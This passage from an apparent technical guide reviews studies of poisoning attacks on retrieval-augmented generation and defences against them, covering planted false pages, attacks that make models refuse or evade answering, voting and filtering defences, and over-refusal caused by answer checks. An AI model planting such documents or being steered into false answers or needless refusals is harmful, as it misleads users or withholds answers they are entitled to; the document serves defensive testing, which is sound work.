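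PoisonedRAG reached a success rate of 90% with five planted texts for each target question. On Natural Questions, it reached 97% in a collection of 2.7 million texts, without access to the retriever. These rates cover only the questions the attacker chose, so the damage to a whole system also depends on how often users ask them.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested 13 attacks, some of which aim to make the system refuse to answer rather than give a false answer. With GPT-4o mini and 100 target questions, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 62% of the time on Natural Questions and 65–91% of the time on four other question sets. These rates are lower than in the original PoisonedRAG study, which they attribute to using a different model because the original one was no longer available.

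They then added more texts containing the right answers to the collection. The table compares PoisonedRAG with the attack that held up best on Natural Questions:

| Attack | True texts added | Retrieved passages that were planted | Attacker's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | None | 96% | 62% | 27% |
| PoisonedRAG | Medium number | 48% | 11% | 65% |
| PoisonedRAG | Large number | 19% | 3% | 89% |
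| Strongest attack | None | 95% | 88% | 4% |
| Strongest attack | Medium number | 40% | 50% | 36% |
| Strongest attack | Large number | 17% | 20% | 74% |

In the original collection, planted texts took almost all of the five places in the prompt, so the model saw hardly any true evidence. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) treats this displacement as a separate failure that happens before the model reads anything. With the medium-sized addition, the strongest attack took fewer places than PoisonedRAG (40% against 48%) but changed the answer far more often, so the two conditions need to be measured separately.

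Extra true texts clearly help, but many companies can't rely on having them. The laptop company has only one page with the current return period, so its collection is more like the original Natural Questions, where retrieval found only one correct text for most questions.

### Four versions of the evidence

These attack studies mostly count false answers. To find out whether a model that can abstain does so, a tester has to ask it the same questions with true, missing and false evidence. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* does this with the GRAB-RAG benchmark, which uses 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 from HotpotQA. The tested models, Phi-4-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, have between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters.

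Every prompt contained five passages. In the supporting version, all five came from the evidence for the right answer. The degraded version replaced two of them with distractors, and the missing version used only distractors. The false version had four distractors and one passage in which a plausible wrong answer replaced the right one. For example, a passage about the singer Tami Lynn named Anne Archer instead. The four distractors did not contain the right answer either, so this version resembles a case where a planted page has displaced the true one.

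The models should answer with the first two versions and abstain with the last two. The study compared five policies:

- The prompt tells the model to use only the documents and doesn't mention abstaining.
- The prompt adds an instruction to abstain if the documents don't contain enough information.
- The model first reasons step by step about whether the documents are sufficient.
- The system also asks the model the question without documents, and abstains if the two answers differ.
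- The system again gets an answer from memory, and a second model checks whether any passage contradicts it. If one does, the system abstains.

The table gives the share of questions answered, averaged over the three models and two question sets:

| Policy | Supporting | Degraded | Missing | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 91.7% | 91.4% | 6.2% | 58.2% |
| Instruction to abstain | 79.3% | 79.0% | 0.3% | 41.6% |
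| Step-by-step reasoning | 78.5% | 76.0% | 0.0% | 37.8% |
| Compare with memory | 33.4% | 32.9% | 0.1% | 13.3% |
| Check passages against memory | 54.7% | 41.3% | 0.2% | 14.0% |

When instructed to abstain, no model answered more than 1% of either question set if the evidence was missing. With one false passage, the models answered between 13.6% (Phi on HotpotQA) and 74.3% (Llama on Natural Questions) of the questions. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted false answer and only 3% were correct, so selective risk was about 97%. A deployer who tested only with missing evidence would have concluded that the instruction worked almost perfectly.

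Step-by-step reasoning lowered the average by 3.8 points, but the whole improvement came from Phi. The average for Llama and Qwen rose from 48.2% to 48.6%. On Natural Questions with degraded evidence, step-by-step reasoning also led Phi to abstain on 26% of the questions it could answer, up from 12% with the plain instruction.

### Why the instruction doesn't catch false evidence

The instruction is to abstain when the documents don't contain enough information, but a document can contain enough information to answer the question and still be false. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would therefore read the passage about Anne Archer and answer "Anne Archer". Thinking longer about whether the passage is sufficient leads to the same conclusion.

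The gap between the two question sets fits this explanation. Under the instruction, the models answered 63% of the Natural Questions set with false evidence but only 20% of the HotpotQA set. The study suggests that a false name disrupts the chain of facts in a HotpotQA question, and that the models may detect the inconsistency. A simpler possible explanation is that the HotpotQA evidence was often incomplete as well as false. HotpotQA questions need two passages, and by the study's description, the false version contains only one of them, altered, plus four distractors. These models are good at abstaining when evidence is incomplete. If this explains the gap, the average of 41.6% understates the effect of false evidence that has no missing passages, and 63% is the better estimate.

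Other features of the test could bias the result in either direction. Only 202 of the Natural Questions and 330 of the HotpotQA questions allowed a clean replacement, and these were easier than the rest. In a check of 200 altered passages, 13% were incoherent, but excluding those raised the average answer rate with false evidence across all five policies only from 33.0% to 34.1%. The models were also small and compressed to run on a home graphics card. Without documents, they answered only 12% of the questions in the false version correctly.

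### Checking the answer against memory

The two cross-checks look much better in the last column of the table, but they also withhold many right answers. When the models had supporting evidence, comparing with memory withheld half of their right answers, and checking the passages withheld 31%. With degraded evidence, each withheld more than half.

Some of the apparent protection comes only from answering fewer questions. With supporting evidence, comparing with memory cut the share of questions answered from 79.3% to 33.4%. Withholding answers at random in the same proportion would lower the rate with false evidence from 41.6% to about 17.5%, close to the 13.3% that comparing with memory achieved. Checking the passages lowered that rate to 14%, which is more than random withholding would explain. Random withholding would have left it at 29% if matched to the check's answer rate with supporting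 evidence, or 22% if matched to its answer rate with degraded evidence.

Both checks rely on the models' memory, which is poor. When the models answered without documents, they stated an average confidence of 91 out of 100, although they got few answers right. The checks therefore often rejected a correct document because it disagreed with a wrong guess. In a diagnostic run with Llama on Natural Questions, the study replaced the remembered answer with the true one, which a real system wouldn't have. The loss of right answers with supporting evidence fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, while protection against false evidence hardly changed. The second check also fails when the model's memory and the false passage contain the same error, because it finds no contradiction.

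The laptop company would probably gain little from either check. Its model has never seen the internal returns policy, so it should have no confident memory to compare with the documents, and both checks then fall back on the original instruction. Phi behaved this way on HotpotQA. It abstained on 95% of questions when given no documents, and comparing with memory lowered its answer rate with false evidence only from 13.6% to 13.0%.

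### Whether confidence falls

An external threshold might still help if confidence fell when the evidence was false. GRAB-RAG's calibration figures don't show whether it did, because GRAB-RAG counts an abstention as correct behaviour but often gives it a confidence of zero. A system that correctly abstained on every false document with zero confidence would get a calibration error of 0.95, close to the worst possible score.

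In *When Context Bites*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how planted texts affect a model's confidence. Llama 3.1 8B answered multi-step questions with five ordinary passages, then with planted texts replacing two of them. With the planted texts, its average token probability was higher and varied less, and ten sampled answers to the same question agreed more closely. A threshold on either token probability or agreement would tend to release the poisoned answers more readily than the clean ones. These results are averages over all poisoned prompts, so they don't show how many false answers a particular threshold would release.

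Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, first identified the questions that a model could answer without documents. GPT-4o got 74 of 100 right. When given three false passages, it got 42 of those 74 wrong. When given three passages retrieved to support the right answer instead, it still got 28 wrong, though some of those passages may not have contained the answer. The false text therefore accounts for only part of the loss.

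Yigit-Sert then rated how assertive each wrong answer sounded, from 0 for a hedged answer to 2 for a definite one. GPT-4o's wrong answers averaged 1.6 points higher with false passages than with genuine ones. Because the scale stops at 2, its wrong answers with genuine passages averaged at most 0.4, so most of them must have been hedged. A definite wrong answer gives the reader less warning than a hedged one. The ratings are one person's judgements, and the two averages cover different sets of errors.

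### Abstentions that repeat the falsehood

A model may abstain without having detected anything wrong. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, altered facts in up to three retrieved passages just before they entered the prompt. This tests the second condition, but it isn't corpus poisoning because the attacker doesn't have to get a document retrieved. The prompt told a compressed Llama 3.1 8B to answer only from the passages and otherwise to reply that it didn't have enough information.

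| Passages altered | Right answers lost | Replies repeating a false value | Replies that abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The last two columns overlap because 57.6% of the replies that repeated a false value, about 80 of 139 by the study's rates, also declined to commit to an answer. An employee who is told that a page gives 90 days, but that there isn't enough information to be sure, has still seen the false figure. A test that recorded such a reply only as an abstention would miss that the false figure was repeated.

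A model may abstain more after an attack because the altered passages no longer answer the question, so the rise in abstentions isn't good evidence that the model detected the attack either. When Fasolino supplied three true but irrelevant passages, the model abstained in all 147 runs, although it answered 84% of the same questions correctly without documents.

The study is small, with 37 distinct questions, many about famous places and people. Fasolino wrote ten of the passages in the collection. Answers counted as abstentions if they contained a listed phrase such as "unclear" or "not provided", and nobody checked these labels against human judgement. The table's rows also cover different mixes of questions, because some passages contained nothing that the software could alter. The percentages could be quite different in another test, but abstention and repetition overlapped, which is a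 good reason to score them separately.

### Abstaining more without answering better

Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, ran five poisoning attacks against six models and sorted the replies into three groups. The model abstained, gave an answer that matched a planted one, or gave some other answer. They call the last group "confusion", although by their definition it can include right answers. These are the averages over the five attacks:

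| Model | Natural Questions: abstains | Planted answer | Other answer | MS MARCO: abstains | Planted answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.4% | 90.2% | 9.4% | 1.6% | 61.6% | 36.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.4% | 89.4% | 10.2% | 2.8% | 55.8% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.2% | 84.8% | 12.0% | 5.4% | 56.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.7% | 71.6% | 6.7% | 13.6% | 50.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.4% | 53.5% | 6.1% | 27.9% | 36.0% | 36.1% |
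| GPT-5 mini | 95.2% | 4.2% | 0.6% | 93.4% | 5.1% | 1.5% |

GPT-5 mini gave far fewer false answers than the other five models because it rarely answered. When it did answer on Natural Questions, it repeated the planted false answer 88% of the time, compared with 88–91% for the other models. These shares were similar even though abstention rates ranged from under 1% to 95%. On MS MARCO, a set of search-engine questions, planted answers made up 77% of GPT-5 mini's answers and 50–63% of the other models' answers.

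GPT-5 mini abstained on 95% of poisoned questions, which prevented most of the harm. But the study has no matching run without planted texts, so we can't tell whether the model refused because it noticed the attack or because it refuses most questions under this prompt. At most 0.6% of its replies on Natural Questions could have been right, so the attack left users with almost no correct answers.

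Results from a single attack can also be misleading. On Natural Questions, Qwen2.5 abstained on 54.5% of questions under one attack and on 8–20% under the other four. Retrieving more passages generally reduced abstention, especially on MS MARCO, where many of the additional answers fell into the "other" group.

### Plant a page in a copy of the collection

The laptop company can test both conditions without touching the live system. The deployer copies the collection, chooses questions from several departments, and writes pages that give false answers in the style of the existing pages. She keeps the model, prompt, retriever and threshold the same. She runs every question on three versions of the collection: the original, one with the planted page added, and one with the planted page replacing the true page. The first run provides the baseline missing from Cui and Liu's table, and the last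 simulates an attack that has displaced the real evidence.

For each question, she saves the retrieved passages and records whether the reply is right, repeats the planted answer, gives another wrong answer or abstains. She should separately mark any abstention that mentions the planted figure. That figure should be one the model is unlikely to guess, such as 90 days, so that she can trace it to the planted page.

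If the planted page never reaches the prompt, the test measures only the retriever. To test whether the model can abstain, the tester can put the page into the prompt by hand. The test should also include questions with only one genuine source page, because the planted page then has the least competition.

### Why the certificate doesn't bind an attacker

On ordinary questions, 22 tests without a failure would be enough to support the 10% target. If the system repeats none of the planted answers in 22 tests, that result supports the target only for planted pages like the ones she wrote, because an attacker could write different ones.

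The certificate limits only the average loss. *C-RAG* (2024) computes such a bound for systems that retrieve documents and tests it on randomly sampled questions. Random sampling is the right way to check an average, but an attacker looks for text that maximizes the loss on a chosen question, and a low average doesn't limit that maximum. If the chosen question makes up one in 1,000 of those asked, its error rate can rise from 0% to 100% while the overall error rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points.

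An attacker can push overall selective risk past the 10% target by reaching a small share of incoming questions. If the laptop system answered every targeted question wrongly, an attacker who reached 5% of questions would raise selective risk to 18%, as calculated earlier. If it instead behaved like the GRAB-RAG average, it would answer 41.6% of targeted questions and get 97% of those answers wrong, however few questions the attacker reached. Selective risk would then rise to 12.4% at the same 5% reach, and would pass the target once the attacker reached about 2.3% of questions.

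Similar guarantees fail in the same way outside language models. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) is about prediction sets for network traffic that use a cutoff calibrated on clean data. An attacker who changes the scores can reduce the share of sets that contain the right label to any level, even almost zero.

The deployer could include attacks in the calibration data. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, found that this can keep prediction sets close to their target coverage over a range of attack strengths, but the result depends on the strength assumed at calibration. They measure an attack's strength by the size of the small changes it makes to an input. Planted documents have no comparable scale, because a page with one altered number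 may do more damage than a page that is false throughout.

Some guarantees hold even when an adversary chooses the inputs. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a method that keeps the error rate low on arbitrary test inputs by abstaining on some of them, while rarely abstaining on ordinary ones. The method needs the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before it makes any predictions, but the laptop system has to answer each employee as she asks.

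*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) gives an upper bound on the average loss when an adversary corrupts some test inputs and the learner can abstain. Let γ be the share of inputs corrupted and α the loss from an abstention, where an error counts as a loss of 1. The average loss is then at most about γα + d/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of examples and d measures how complex the learner's possible rules are. If an error costs €50 and an abstention €10, α is 0.2. If the attacker corrupts 5% of questions, the first term is 0.01, or €0.50 per question, compared with €2.50 if the system answered all the corrupted questions wrongly. In principle, then, abstention can cut the loss from an attack to a fifth. But for a rule as complex as a large language model, d would almost certainly exceed the number of examples a company could label.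 The second term would then be greater than 1, and the bound would hold even if every answer were wrong.

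## Count the refusals that attacks and defences cause

The attacker in the previous tests wanted employees to read "90 days", but another attacker may only want to stop them from reading "30 days". An employee who gets "I don't know" has no claim to check and will probably assume that the company never wrote a policy. Selective risk won't reveal the attack either, because it measures errors only among the questions the model answers.

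### Attacks that make a system refuse

*Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) showed that one planted document can make a model refuse a question even when the other passages in the prompt are genuine and contain the answer. The model replies that it lacks information or that answering would be unsafe. A business could use such a document to keep bad reviews out of AI-generated summaries. The retriever returned the planted document for more than 97% of the targeted questions and never for unrelated ones, so people who asked about other subjects would notice nothing.

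*When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this attack and several others on nine models, with 200 questions from each of three sets. It excludes questions that a model failed to answer without an attack, because including them would have inflated the results. The table gives the share of the remaining questions that the model refused. The filter in the last column screens new documents for instructions aimed at the model.

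| Attack | Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | GPT-5.2, Natural Questions | GPT-5.2, HotpotQA | GPT-5.2, HotpotQA, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafran and colleagues | 63.7% | 21.5% | 25.2% | 6.5% |
| MutedRAG | 74.8% | 5.6% | 4.6% | 3.1% |
| WDoS | 40.8% | 25.0% | 87.7% | 0.0% |
| TabooRAG (Li and colleagues) | 61.6% | 76.3% | 94.5% | 76.0% |

MutedRAG and the attack by Shafran and colleagues were much less effective against GPT-5.2 than against Llama 3, and the filter stopped WDoS. TabooRAG triggers safety refusals by making an ordinary question look risky to answer. Its documents contain no instructions for the model, so the filter catches few of them. On MS MARCO, the third question set, TabooRAG made GPT-5.2 refuse 68.5% of questions.

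An attack works only if the retriever returns its document and the document then influences the model, and these two conditions explain the difference. On Natural Questions, the retriever returned Shafran and colleagues' document for 96% of questions, but GPT-5.2 refused in only about 22% of those cases. The retriever returned TabooRAG's document for 82% of questions, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 93% of those cases.

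No defence that Li and colleagues tried worked on all three question sets. Rewording the user's question cut TabooRAG's success rate on MS MARCO from 68.5% to 43.8% but did almost nothing on the other two sets. A fake-news classifier helped on Natural Questions and HotpotQA but not on MS MARCO. A second step that checked each refusal lowered the rate by at most 2.5 points, because the planted document also supplies a plausible reason to refuse. Some filters increased refusals, probably because they removed genuine passages and left the planted one. Adding more true text nearly defeated PoisonedRAG in the earlier tests, but TabooRAG kept most of its effect even when the prompt included all the documents known to contain the right answer.

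### Non-answers that a refusal counter misses

A system can also fail to answer without saying so. Asked about the origin of "Hotel California", it might discuss the song at length, mention that sources disagree, and never commit to an answer. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, caused such replies with one planted document per question. They used 100 questions from each of three sets, all of which the system had answered properly before the attack, and had a language model grade how useful each reply was:

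| Model | Natural Questions: evasive | Natural Questions: refused | HotpotQA: evasive | HotpotQA: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 92.3% | 1.0% | 79.9% | 13.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 88.2% | 1.9% | 82.1% | 14.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 81.8% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 4.5% |

On Natural Questions, Llama 2 7B failed to give a useful answer 93% of the time, but a tester who counted only refusals would have reported a coverage of 99%. A standard refusal classifier detected almost no refusals on any question set, even HotpotQA, where the grader had found up to 14.5%. The percentages may not hold for a current system, because the models in the main tests are old and the study's tests on commercial models were small, but the counting problem doesn't depend on the model.

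Evasive replies also resemble a good response to a real conflict, such as two undated returns policies that disagree. A tester therefore has to read the passages before judging such a reply. If the planted page is the only source of disagreement, the tester should count the question as one that the attack kept the model from answering.

### A cautious system is easier to silence

A system that always answers is immune to attacks that trigger refusals, but it will repeat false claims from its documents. Making it more cautious reduces that risk but exposes it to those attacks. Shafran and colleagues found that models with higher scores on existing safety measures were more vulnerable to their attack. This is a correlation across a handful of models, but it makes sense because the attack exploits a model's readiness to refuse.

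A confidence threshold has the same weakness. Suppose a planted page lowers the system's confidence in "30 days" from 0.95 to 0.87. The employee still gets her answer if the threshold is 0.85, but not if it is a stricter 0.90. In Cui and Liu's tests, GPT-5 mini abstained on 95% of poisoned questions. It would have been the easiest of their six models to attack for someone who wanted to block answers, even though its abstentions made it look like the safest.

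The harm a refusal does depends on what happens after it. If an attacker reaches 50 of every 1,000 questions at the laptop company and the system refuses them all, staff answer them at a cost of €500. If the system gives 50 false answers instead, the cost is €2,500. Abstaining is still the better choice by the reasoning behind Chow's rule, because the employee gets her answer from someone else. A public search tool usually has no staff to answer the questions it refuses. If a restaurant's owner has planted a page to hide reports of food poisoning, a refusal keeps those reports from the user, as the owner intended.

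### Answer from each passage separately and vote

If all the passages share one prompt, a single planted passage can influence how the model reads the others. One defence is to have the model answer from each passage separately and then take a vote.

Suppose the retriever returns ten passages. Seven lead to "30 days", one leads to "14 days", and two contain nothing usable, so the vote is 7 to 1. An attacker does the most damage by replacing passages that support "30 days" with ones that support "14 days". Replacing two leaves 5 to 3, and "30 days" still wins. Replacing three leaves a tie at 4 to 4. Each replacement cuts the lead by two, so the right answer survives as long as the number of replacements is less than half the original lead of six.

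The deployer sees only the vote after any attack. If she assumes that at most two passages are planted, she could have the system answer only when the lead is greater than four. Two planted passages can't both change the winner and create a lead that large, so every released answer is the one the clean passages would have given. But an attacker who only wants the system to abstain can succeed with one planted passage, which turns a vote of 7 to 1 into 6 to 2, a lead of exactly four.

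Real answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" should be votes for the same thing. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called RobustRAG that handles this in two ways. The first extracts keywords from each separate answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and gives the model only the common ones to write the final reply. The second combines the model's next-token probabilities from each group of passages. Since a probability can't exceed 1, one corrupted group has only a limited effect on the total.

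These limits sometimes let RobustRAG certify an answer, which means proving that it will be right for a given number of planted passages, whatever they contain and wherever they rank. The proof holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack and certified 38%. Ordinary RAG answered 69% correctly but could certify none. In tests with actual attacks, RobustRAG cut their success rate from over 90% to about 10%.

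The certificate has a narrow scope. Xiang and colleagues mainly tested one planted passage among ten. The proof also uses the reference answer, so it gives an accuracy rate for a test set but doesn't show whether a particular live answer is safe. And it can't help unless useful genuine passages outnumber planted ones. The laptop company has a single page on the return period, so one planted page ties the vote and a second gives the planted answer a majority.

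Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, measured what happens as planted passages take up more of the prompt. They used Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions and compared RobustRAG's keyword version with their own defence, TrustRAG:

| Share of passages planted | Ordinary RAG, right | RobustRAG, right | RobustRAG, planted answer | TrustRAG, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71% | 61% | – | 82% |
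| 20% | 26% | 51% | 27% | 82% |
| 40% | 4% | 37% | 46% | 83% |
| 60% | 3% | 23% | 63% | 84% |
| 80% | 2% | 15% | 75% | 85% |
| 100% | 2% | 11% | 83% | 83% |

RobustRAG repeated the planted answer on 27% of questions even when only a fifth of the passages were planted. That fits the earlier finding that retrieval returns only one correct text for most of these questions. Without any attack, voting lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points for Llama and 31 for GPT-4o, which got 45% of questions right, against 76% with ordinary RAG.

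*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) adds information about each document's reliability, such as its search rank, and uses it to weight the documents it samples. Its guarantee holds "with high probability". If the ratings are good, one well-rated page could outweigh several doubtful ones, which an equal vote doesn't allow. Xiang and colleagues deliberately left such information out because attackers can manipulate rankings and dates. How easily a rating can be manipulated depends on who controls it. An outsider can push a web page up the search results, but would find it harder to change a list that the company keeps itself.

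### Filter passages by what they say

TrustRAG is designed to remove planted passages before the model answers. It first divides the retrieved passages into two clusters by meaning and discards a cluster whose passages are suspiciously similar, because passages written for the same attack tend to be unusually alike. The model then writes out information about the question from its training, compares this with the remaining passages, and chooses which source to rely on.

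Clustering does little against a single planted passage, because it has no near-copies. With one-fifth of the passages planted, clustering alone let the false answer through on 50% of questions, compared with 73% for ordinary RAG. Adding the comparison with memory lowered this to 9%.

TrustRAG's accuracy barely changes from the top of the table to the bottom. When every passage is planted, the right answers can't have come from the documents, so most of the 83% must have come from the model's memory. Llama got 70% of these questions right with no documents. The test shows that TrustRAG can ignore bad documents when the model can answer without them. TrustRAG, like GRAB-RAG's cross-checks, would offer much less protection for questions about a returns policy that wasn't in the model's training data.

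*RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for a passage with too much influence. Its filter generates an answer from all five passages, then five more, each with a different passage left out. A passage scores high if removing it changes the answer a lot or makes the model less uncertain, and the filter discards the highest-scoring passage. This takes six generations instead of one.

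On Natural Questions with 10% of the examples poisoned, attacks succeeded 10.1% of the time with an ordinary retriever and 7.2% with one trained to rank false passages lower. The filter cut both rates to zero. But each test condition had only 33 to 190 questions open to attack. By the binomial bound used for the threshold, the true rate could still be as high as 6.7% after no successes in 33 questions, or 1.2% after none in 190.

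An attacker could also evade the filter by planting two pages that both give 90 days, because removing either one leaves the answer unchanged. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but hadn't yet measured it. The filter may also discard an honest warranty page when it is the only one with the return period, because removing it changes the answer more than removing any other page. The system would then probably abstain, and the tester would record another failed attack. The study reports attack success and two measures of retrieval quality, but no refusal rate, so we can't tell from its results how often this happened.

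### A test on building regulations

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis, gives the most detailed count of refusals under attack. It tested only LightRAG, with one commercial DeepSeek model, on official guidance to the UK building regulations. The 150 questions ask for facts such as the minimum width of an escape stair. The thesis registered ten hypotheses and their tests before the first attack, which made it harder to choose a favourable measure afterwards.

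An attack counted as successful only if the reply contained the attacker's value, left out the right one and wasn't a refusal. With five planted passages per question, attacks succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions, or 22%. But about 60% of the replies lacked the right value, so the success rate understated the damage. In a small side test with three fabricated amendment notices, all 18 replies repeated the false value as current law, but none counted as a successful attack because they also mentioned the true value as the old rule.

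LightRAG also builds a knowledge graph, a network of the things named in the documents and the relations between them. Attacks aimed at the graph succeeded on 22 of 150 questions, fewer than attacks on the text, although the thesis predicted that they would work better.

In a later experiment, outside the registered tests, the model rated its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5:

| Documents | Answers rated 5 | Right, of those | Calibration error | AUROC |
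|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95% | 91.4% | 0.104 | 0.650 |
| Poisoned | 75% | 61.6% | 0.309 | 0.489 |

An AUROC of 0.489 is no better than chance, so no threshold on this rating could have separated right answers from wrong ones. The poisoned run targeted only half of the 150 questions, but its figures cover all of them. Among the targeted questions, probably fewer than 61.6% of the top-rated answers were right.

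### Defences that work by refusing

The thesis then tested three defences in every combination. The origin filter favours passages from files on an approved list and checks each file's digital fingerprint. The graph check removes relations that contradict a table of official values. The answer check uses a second model to compare each sentence of the reply with its cited sources, and withholds the reply unless the sources support it.

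These tests used the graph attack, with 72 poisoned questions and 78 clean ones, each asked three times. The registered criterion allowed an attack success rate of up to 7.9%, half the rate without a defence. The table counts refusals as wrong in the two columns for right answers:

| Defence | Attack success | Poisoned questions refused | Poisoned questions right | Clean questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
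| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42% | 90% |
| Origin filter | 2.3% | 0% | 86% | 92% |
| Graph check | 16.7% | 0% | 45% | 87% |
| Answer check | 4.6% | 72% | 5% | 15% |
| Origin filter and graph check | 1.9% | 1% | 84% | 91% |
| Origin filter and answer check | 0.0% | 77% | 19% | 32% |
| Graph check and answer check | 4.6% | 69% | 7% | 18% |

With all three defences on, no attack succeeded, but the system refused 80% of the poisoned questions and got only 17% right. Six of the seven combinations met the criterion. The four that included the answer check did so by refusing 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions, and they lost 58 to 74 points of accuracy on clean ones.

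The origin filter alone had better coverage and selective risk than the origin filter with the answer check, though the combination had lower attack success. The filter alone answered every poisoned question, with a selective risk of 14%. Adding the check cut coverage to 23%, with a selective risk of 16%. The check rejected right answers at about the same rate as wrong ones.

Used alone, the answer check was worse than random refusal. It released 28% of the answers to poisoned questions, and 83% of those were wrong, compared with 58% when the system answered everything. The check tests whether the sources support the answer, and a planted passage strongly supports the false one. In the registered tests, the check withheld replies only because it couldn't confirm them, never because it found a source that contradicted them. This may be partly because LightRAG cites whole files, which made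 the checker compare each sentence with many unrelated passages. The check might work better with exact citations.

Refusals still have some value. At the laptop company's costs of €50 per error and €10 per refusal, 100 poisoned questions would cost about €2,890 with no defence, €1,880 with the answer check and €720 with the origin filter. But on clean questions the answer check costs at least €330 more per 100 than no defence, so it would save money only if at least a quarter of all questions were poisoned.

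The table also shows why testers can't add up the effects of separate defences. The origin filter alone raised the share of poisoned questions answered correctly by 44 points, but by only 15 when the answer check was already on, because the check still withheld answers that the filter had corrected.

### What the origin filter lets through

The origin filter worked without judging the content of any document. Every genuine document in the test was on the approved list, so the filter had little chance to remove good evidence. In a separate registered test on clean documents, it caused no measurable loss of accuracy. The lower confidence limit was a loss of 4.6 points, within the permitted 5. A variant that consulted a different part of the graph lost 32 points, so the result depends heavily on how the filter is set up.

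The filter can't distinguish a planted page from a new official one, since neither is on the approved list. To test whether this harms answers that rely on new official pages, He added a genuine 2026 amendment and asked 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered 3 correctly without the amendment, 16 when it was added and listed, and 17 when it was added but not listed. The filter therefore did not seem to harm answers that relied on an unlisted document.

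The origin filter did no harm because it hadn't blocked the document. When LightRAG builds its graph, it writes short descriptions that merge information from several files without recording which file each fact came from. These descriptions enter the prompt alongside the passages, but the filter checks only the passages. In the thesis, the amendment's wording reached the model through the descriptions in 14 of the 16 traceable cases. Planted text can take the same route. All five attacks that succeeded despite the filter did so without a planted passage among the cited sources. In two similar cases from a later run, the false claim was traced to the graph's descriptions.

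A company can close this gap by checking documents before the system indexes them, which keeps unapproved text out of the graph. But until someone approved the amendment, the system would presumably get about 3 of those 20 questions right, not 17. A deployer who filters by origin therefore also needs a quick and secure way to approve new documents, because an attacker who can get a page onto the approved list can bypass the filter.

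These results come from one system, one model and one set of documents, and the person who ran the analysis also wrote the questions. Of the two main attacks, the defences were tested only against the weaker one, the graph attack. The thesis also tested attacks designed to get past each defence. None did better, but none involved revising the text after a failed attempt, as a determined attacker would. The exact percentages may not carry over to another system, but the difference between a defence that restores right answers and one that withholds them is too large to depend on such details.

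### Report attack success with refusals and clean accuracy

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without the refusal rate on the same poisoned questions and the accuracy on clean ones, because a system that refused every question would have an attack success rate of zero. Zhou and colleagues make this point when they set out what a defence should achieve. The thesis found that none of the defence papers it reviewed reported how many questions the system refused.

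At the laptop company, the tester can reuse her runs with and without the planted page. She only needs to add a fifth group, for replies that discuss the question without answering it. The five groups' shares add up to 100%, so if a defence turns false answers into refusals, the table will show the change. She still marks refusals that mention the planted figure. She compares the two runs question by question to see which refusals the attack caused, then repeats both with the defence switched off to find the refusals the defence caused.

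After launch, an attack that makes the system refuse to answer is easy to miss, because the betting alarm described earlier reacts only to released answers and would not go off as refusals rose. The company can track refusals by subject and save the passages that were in the prompt each time. If the warranty page was in the prompt and the system still declined to give the return period, someone should read the other four passages for signs of an attack.

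## Check whether the results hold for current models and products

Most controlled experiments so far have used open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, because researchers can run them thousands of times cheaply and read the hidden states that probes need. But the laptop company will probably buy access to a much stronger commercial model, and its employees may already be asking chatbots that search the web. Some of the newest models are much better at declining questions they can't answer from memory. There is far less evidence on how they handle missing, contradictory or false documents.

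### Questions with no definite answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Some questions rest on a false premise, have no known answer or leave out a necessary detail. For example, one user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight. Any reply that avoided a definite answer counted as an abstention, including a request for the missing detail.

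The models abstained almost every time on one set of questions that nobody can answer, but almost never on a set of medical questions with missing information. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had about the same average abstention rate on questions where they should have abstained.

Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, even in mathematics and science, where this training usually helps. When the researchers deleted the facts from a mathematics problem and left only the final question, the models often invented the missing numbers. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions but didn't improve its abstention, and sometimes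 reduced it.

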